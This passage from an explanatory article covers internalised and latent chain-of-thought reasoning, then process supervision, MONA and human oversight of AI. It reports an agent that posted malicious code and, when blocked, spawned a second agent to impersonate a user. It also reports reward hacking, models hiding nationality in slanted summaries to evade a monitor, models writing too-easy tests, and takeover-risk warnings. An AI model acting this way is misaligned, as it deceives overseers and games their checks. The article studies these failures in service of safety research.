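$$\hat{c}_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + \left\lfloor \frac{\hat{c}_{k-1}}{10} \right\rfloor,$$

where the last term is the carry, and the answer digit is the remainder when $\hat{c}_k$ is divided by 10. For 12 × 34, the units column gives 2 × 4 = 8. The tens column gives 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, so the digit is 0 and the carry is 1. The hundreds column gives 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, which completes 408. With four-digit numbers, the fourth answer digit needs four products of its own and a carry that depends on six others.

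Once the network had learned the easy digits, only the middle ones still produced gradients, but their loss stopped falling. Bai and colleagues changed single digits of the question and found that the network's middle answer digits were not affected by all the digits they should depend on. Training had settled on a solution that lacked these dependencies, and small changes to the weights didn't lead out of it.

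The internalised network did have the connections. In its first layer, each attention head attended to one digit from each number and stored information about the product of those two digits at the current position. In the second layer, the position that output an answer digit collected the stored products required for that digit. Bai and colleagues could also read the running sum from the internalised network's hidden state with a linear formula, much more accurately than from the network trained on answers. The internalised network represented digits with sines and cosines, as Nanda and colleagues' network did for modular addition.

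The written steps in the training text multiplied the first number by one digit of the second at a time and added up the rows, while the network seems to gather its products by column. So a network can internalise written steps without carrying out the same steps internally, although Bai and colleagues only partly worked out this network's method.

They then repaired training on answers by adding one loss. At each of the eight answer digits, a linear readout from two attention heads had to predict the running sum. If $z_k^h$ is the prediction from head $h$, the total loss is

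$$L = L_{\text{answer}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{2}\sum_{h=1}^{2} \frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=0}^{7}\left(z_k^h - \hat{c}_k\right)^2,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the extra term. The two-layer network then got 99% of the products right.

The running sums are intermediate states of long multiplication, so the extra loss is still process supervision, and someone has to know the algorithm to calculate the targets. Bai and colleagues describe their result as success without chain-of-thought supervision, since the model never sees written steps. The extra loss requires only eight numbers per problem, compared with 46 tokens for a full trace in Deng and colleagues' format. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the remedy is specific to multiplication.

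*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (Wei, 2026) argues that the distant connections come from the format and the architecture, not from multiplication itself. Wei placed the products of all pairs of binary digits on a grid, so that each step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells. A network with 321 adjustable values learned the rule for a single step from examples that paired a random intermediate state with the correct next state, for numbers of 2 to 6 bits. Applied repeatedly, the network got every test product right for numbers of up to 4,096 bits.

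This is impressive length generalisation from process supervision, but the network still has to carry out the steps. At 4,096 bits, it updates a grid of about 34 million cells around 4,100 times. Wei also had to supply the layout and the correct next states. Five other designs, including transformers, learned the single step perfectly on the same grid but failed when they had to repeat it on larger inputs.

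### Steps in vectors instead of words

After full internalisation, a model can use only its fixed number of layers to compute the answer. Another approach drops the words but keeps the repeated passes through the network. Normally, only the chosen token goes back into the model, so most of the information in its last hidden vector is lost. Coconut, a method from Hao and colleagues, feeds the vector itself back in as the next input, which they call a continuous thought.

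The extra passes let the model do more computation in sequence, as they do in looped transformers. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that looped transformers can carry out any deterministic computation that written steps allow, using as many loops as there are written steps.

Coconut still learns from written steps. At stage $k$ of training, continuous thoughts replace the first $k$ steps, and the loss covers only the remaining text. A thought doesn't have to encode the step it replaced, as long as it helps the model write what comes next. Training is slow because each thought depends on the one before it and needs a separate pass through the model.

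Hao and colleagues tested GPT-2 on logic questions that require finding a path through a network of linked concepts. Models that wrote out their steps often used links that didn't exist or ended at the wrong concept. Coconut replaces written steps with vectors, and it became more accurate as it replaced more steps. Hao and colleagues suggest that one vector can represent several possible next steps, so the model can explore them together and rule some out later, whereas a written step commits it to one.

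Later methods change what goes back into the network or how it learns:

- CODI trains a model's hidden states to match those of a version that writes its steps, as *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) explains.
- SoftThinking feeds back a mixture of the vectors for all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities. *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026) describes this method and the next.
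- SoftCoT uses a small model to produce the hidden thoughts for a larger one, and trains only the connection between them.

It is less clear that the vectors do the reasoning. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, found that disturbing Coconut's hidden thoughts had little effect, while disturbing written steps had a larger one. On two question-answering benchmarks, Coconut consistently relied on accidental patterns in the data.

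*What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Chen, Leong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether hidden thoughts can develop without step supervision. The researchers trained GPT-2 models on about 386,000 grade-school word problems, starting each from a copy that had already learned to write the steps.

| Training | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Steps written out | 43.1 |
| Answers only, no hidden thoughts | 18.7 |
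| Answers only, six hidden thoughts | 18.3 |
| Hidden thoughts gradually replace written steps | 31.2 |
| The same, with thoughts pulled toward fixed vectors for the steps | 23.2 |
| The same, with a decoder that reconstructs each step from one thought | 34.9 |
| The same, with a decoder and two thoughts per step | 39.1 |

The last three rows all use gradual replacement. Without it, giving the model room for hidden thoughts did not help. The training signal from the answer was much weaker at the later thoughts than at the first, and the thoughts drifted away from the vectors that represent written steps. Abbe and colleagues had proved a similar result for scratchpads without targets.

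The pattern held for a larger model, Llama-3.2-1B, which scored 60.2% with written steps, 33.8% when trained on answers with hidden thoughts, and 33.0% when trained on answers alone. On the ProntoQA logic problems, gradually replacing the written steps scored 97.4%, better than the 80.8% from writing them out. Training on answers scored 78.6% with or without hidden thoughts.

Looped transformers learned useful hidden steps from answers alone, but their tasks repeated one simple operation. Word problems mix different operations, which may be why answers alone gave Chen, Leong and colleagues' models too little guidance.

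### The steps that training still needs

Internalisation removes the step tokens when the model is used, along with most of the delay, but someone still has to supply the steps for training. Deng and colleagues used about 808,000 worked multiplications for each length, and deleting 246 tokens at eight per pass takes at least 31 passes through the data. Coconut needs written steps too, and Chen, Leong and colleagues list the reliance on them as a limitation. Internalisation doesn't help find the steps for a task that nobody can solve.

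A model might be able to internalise steps it learned to write under outcome rewards, because the deletion procedure doesn't depend on where the steps came from. The experiments above used steps from prepared data. A model's own solutions would probably vary more in length and method, which could make gradual deletion less stable.

Dropping the steps also removes the readable record of the model's work. If an internalised model gets a product wrong, nobody can see which partial product or carry caused the error, and a process reward model has no steps to score. Written steps can also mislead, as when Barman and colleagues' models gave correct sums after incorrect states, but a reader can at least discover the mismatch.

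Deng and colleagues suggest recovering the hidden steps by examining the model's internal activity. Bai and colleagues did this with the running sum, but they knew to look for it because they knew long multiplication. A decoder like the one Chen, Leong and colleagues trained must be trained on written steps, and it can recover information that the model doesn't use. When they added the decoder to training on answers alone, accuracy stayed at 18.2%, because the model stored the information the decoder recovers but bypassed most of its hidden thoughts when it answered.

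## What the requirement means for human oversight

Some people who work on AI safety want models to keep writing human-readable steps, even where computing with hidden vectors would be faster. They want to judge a system by how it works, because they expect its results to become hard to measure or easy to fake.

### Work whose results nobody can measure

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun made this case in 2022 for Ought, which was building the research assistant Elicit. In an outcome-based system, training adjusts all the parts together until the final results score well. In a process-based system, people understand each step and supervise it directly. Stuhlmüller and Byun write that their post contains almost no new ideas. They credit any new ones mainly to Paul Christiano, who previously led alignment research at OpenAI, and to Jon Uesato, whose comparison of the two kinds of supervision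 on word problems appeared later that year.

Their first argument concerns tasks whose outcomes can't be used for training. A developer who wants a model to predict the effects of a policy over thirty years can't wait thirty years for each training signal. But people already trust some work without having seen the results of similar work. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it.

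A process-based system could take a similar approach to a question such as whether iron supplements would help a particular person. It would define the question precisely, search for studies, discard those with a high risk of bias or a very different population, and combine the rest. A person can check each step without ever learning whether the supplements helped.

The second argument is that people depend less on a measure the system could game if they choose each part of the system because they understand why it will do its job. Any measure of success is a stand-in for what people want, and it may be easier for a capable system to raise the measure by tampering with a sensor than by doing the work.

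Stuhlmüller and Byun also expect strong pressure to train on outcomes. Developers can almost always improve a system's overall score by training all its parts together on that score, but the parts then no longer have separate meanings that people can check. They suggest that a process-based system could be designed to reject such changes. A reader objected that its operators would still be under strong pressure to optimise for the outcome. DeepSeek's decision to set process reward models aside, partly because of the extra computation they required, suggests that this pressure is real.

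### High scores and real help

The worry about outcomes has since become more urgent. In November 2026, Christiano, who had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, began a series of lectures in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he meant that AI systems pursuing goals would be in charge and people couldn't stop them. He put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. This is a personal judgement, and he said the risk is hard to quantify.

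Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), he and the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton have raised the concern that this training rewards a model for scoring highly, which isn't the same as helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. When people rate only the finished answer, the training is a form of outcome supervision in which the outcome is a person's opinion.

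Christiano's example came from a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. According to Field, an agent based on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site for sharing software, to complete a challenge. When a human maintainer blocked it, the agent created a second agent that posed as a user and argued that the request was reasonable. A grader that checked only whether the agent had completed the challenge could have counted this as a success. But the example doesn't show what kind of training led to the behaviour.

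Testing may not reveal such problems either. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's warning that AI systems can notice when they are being tested and adjust to what the evaluator seems to want. This resembles a shortcut, because good behaviour on the tests may not carry over to other situations.

*Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) summarises an interview in which Christiano says he expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans.

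### Limited to methods people already have

The objection that a supervisor must already know the algorithm applies here too. If people have to understand every step, a system may be limited to methods they already know. Ought's post partly answers this by pointing out that the system can divide up a task itself, and that people can supervise this step too. Nobody then has to plan the whole solution in advance, but people still have to understand each piece.

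Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision" / MONA*, argues that the loss of capability could be very large, even "potentially infinite", meaning that the system might be unable to do anything significant. He is responding to a version of the idea from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, in which the model thinks without being able to affect the outside world, then proposes a step, such as sending an email. People check a sample of these proposals before anyone carries them out, and training uses only their judgement of how good each step looks. The model can think for hours in a way nobody can read, but its proposal has to make sense to the people checking it.

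Byrnes agrees that this avoids rewarding harmful actions whose effects nobody noticed. His objection is that useful steps would often go unrewarded too, for three reasons:

- **The judge lacks context.** Suppose a model designing an aeroplane proposes asking a supplier at what temperature it tempers the steel for its bolts. To pick this question out of a thousand that sound equally sensible, the judge might have to redo much of the design work.
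- **The judge can't see what the model doesn't know.** A model might propose buying a $225 laser safety standard because it is unsure about a rule. The judge can't tell whether it is really unsure, so training rewards requests that look informative, whether or not they resolve the model's own uncertainty.
- **Some good steps make no sense to people in advance.** In a 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move, now known as move 37, that looked like a mistake to top players and turned out to be brilliant.

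Byrnes says his view depends on what future AI will look like. He expects it to use actor-critic, model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system learns a model of the world and plans with it, while one part chooses actions and another estimates how well things are going. He compares this to how a person's brain learns over a lifetime. He warns that his conclusions might not apply to AI based on language models, and says the penalty might be zero or even negative for the systems that existed when he wrote. He also assumes that nobody can read the model's uncertainty from its internal activity.

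These assumptions matter most for the first reason. Byrnes needs a judge who can find the one useful proposal among many because he assumes nothing else steers the model toward it. A language model has already learned from human text what steps competent people tend to take, so the judge has less to teach it. The third reason seems to apply to any design. If nobody can see why a step is good until its results appear, a judge who approves steps in advance can't reward it.

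### Approving a step before its results are known

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed a similar training method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (*MONA*, 2025). "Myopic optimisation" means that training judges each step by its own reward and ignores later rewards. "Non-myopic approval" means that each step's reward includes an overseer's prediction of how useful the step will be later.

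Let $r_i$ be the ordinary reward for step $i$, $A_i$ the overseer's approval, and $T$ the last step. Leaving out the lower weight that later rewards often get, the two methods train step $i$ to increase

$$\underbrace{r_i + r_{i+1} + \dots + r_T}_{\text{ordinary reinforcement learning}} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \underbrace{r_i + A_i}_{\text{MONA}}.$$

MONA is a form of step scoring whose main benefit is removing the incentive to use an early step to make a later score easier to fake. Step scoring alone doesn't remove this incentive, because if training adds the step scores together, the early step still gets credit for the later score. For the same reason, the approval given to a step can't depend on what happens after it. This rules out labels like those in *Math-Shepherd*, which are based on how many continuations reach the right answer.

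### A loan decision with a hidden reason

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on made-up loan applications. A model first summarised each application, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The first model was supposed to ignore nationality, and a second model penalised any mention of it in the summary.

The researchers made nationality predict the rewarded decision perfectly. Every applicant the model should accept was Welsh, and every applicant it should reject was English. Whether an applicant's income exceeded their expenses matched the rewarded decision only 70% of the time, so a model that ignored nationality could be right about 70% of the time at best.

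The researchers trained models with ordinary reinforcement learning and with MONA, using the same rewards and five random seeds for each. Both kinds of model learned to avoid the penalty, which stayed below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher than was possible without using nationality, and their scores fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications. The MONA models scored about as well as possible without nationality, and changing it did not affect their scores.

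The ordinary models encoded the applicant's nationality in the tone of their summaries. One applicant was a 38-year-old teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113. The summary described her as having "a very low debt-to-income ratio" when she was Welsh and "very little disposable income" when she was English. Neither summary mentioned nationality, but the tone was enough for the model to make its decision.

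Only ordinary training encourages slanted summaries, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose a correct decision earns 1 point, and a slanted summary raises the expected reward from 0.7 to 1. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the summary with that gain. Under MONA, the summary's only reward comes from the nationality check, which scores slanted and neutral summaries the same.

The nationality check did not cause the model to hide its reasoning. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary model still hid it. They suggest that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training. In another test, they kept the short-sighted training but based approval on the decisions a fixed copy of a model made from each summary. The summaries became slanted again, which shows why approval must not depend on results.

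A similar problem appeared in a second experiment, in which a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program itself. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were correct but too easy. Models trained with MONA scored lower on their own tests, but their programs did better on tests that the researchers had held back.

### How much the overseer has to understand

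Approving a step is easier than specifying it, but how much easier depends on how the overseer decides whether to approve it. The table lists some of the options Farquhar and colleagues describe, from safest to least safe.

| How the overseer decides | Which steps can earn approval |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves after this step | Only steps that they could build on |
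| Predicts how useful the step will be if the model carries on | Steps whose value they can see in advance |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market | Steps that the predictor understands, possibly including tricks that it doesn't report |
| Finishes the task themselves in a simulator and uses the score | Also steps that nudge them into completing a trick without realising |
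| Lets the model finish the task in the real setting and uses the score | Anything that scores well, as in ordinary reinforcement learning |

The first option comes close to the original objection, because the overseer must be able to complete the task. Farquhar and colleagues expect the second to be right in many cases, since judging a plan is easier than producing one and carrying it out. In the third, tools and other people can help the overseer. A model can also explain why its step is a good idea, although this gives it more opportunity to mislead the judge. Byrnes accepts that thorough audits with AI help would reduce the loss of capability, but doubts that they would eliminate it.

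An overseer who knows only a mediocre algorithm can train a model that improves on it. Suppose an overseer plans round trips by always going to the nearest unvisited city, and can work out how long the trip would be if they finished it this way from any point. A model that always picks the next city with the shortest estimated trip will never produce a longer trip than the overseer would, and may produce a shorter one. Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this result, assuming that the estimates are exact and that training works perfectly. Their other theorem guarantees the best possible result, but only if the overseer can predict how well the best strategy would do from every point, which comes close to knowing the best algorithm.

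Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it would be difficult or impossible for a model trained with MONA to learn something like AlphaGo's move 37. They also say that MONA can't prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as writing a program that just returns the expected test answers. Designers therefore have to keep each step small enough to judge accurately. A model could also still cheat over several steps for some other reason, because MONA only removes the incentive to learn to do so. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the day, because the risks of those systems were still limited.

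### Correct everywhere, but impossible to follow

A procedure is legible if a person can follow each step and see why it is there. This is different from being general. Adding columns while ignoring the carries is easy to follow but gives wrong answers. Nanda and colleagues' network, however, learned to add correctly modulo 113 before anyone knew it was using rotations around a circle. A larger model could learn a procedure that works on every input but nobody can follow.

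Teaching a model the steps of a known algorithm aims to produce a procedure that is both general and understandable to people. Training on final answers can produce a general procedure, but it doesn't encourage one that people can understand. Approving steps in advance favours those that people can understand, so it may exclude a procedure that is general but can't be explained.

When people can state exactly what counts as a right answer, they may not need to understand the procedure that produces it. For example, the formal proof of Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm shows that the algorithm is correct, even to someone who can't follow how it works. A thirty-year policy forecast can't be proved correct in this way, because nobody can specify the right answer in advance or check the forecast in time, so people have to rely on the reasons behind it.

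A model's written reasons can mislead, as the loan summaries did, because they may not reflect the computation that produced the answer. MONA only requires an overseer to judge the model's actions, so it doesn't depend on the model being honest about its reasons. A developer could still use it with a model that reasons in hidden vectors, as long as the model's actions are small enough for the overseer to judge.
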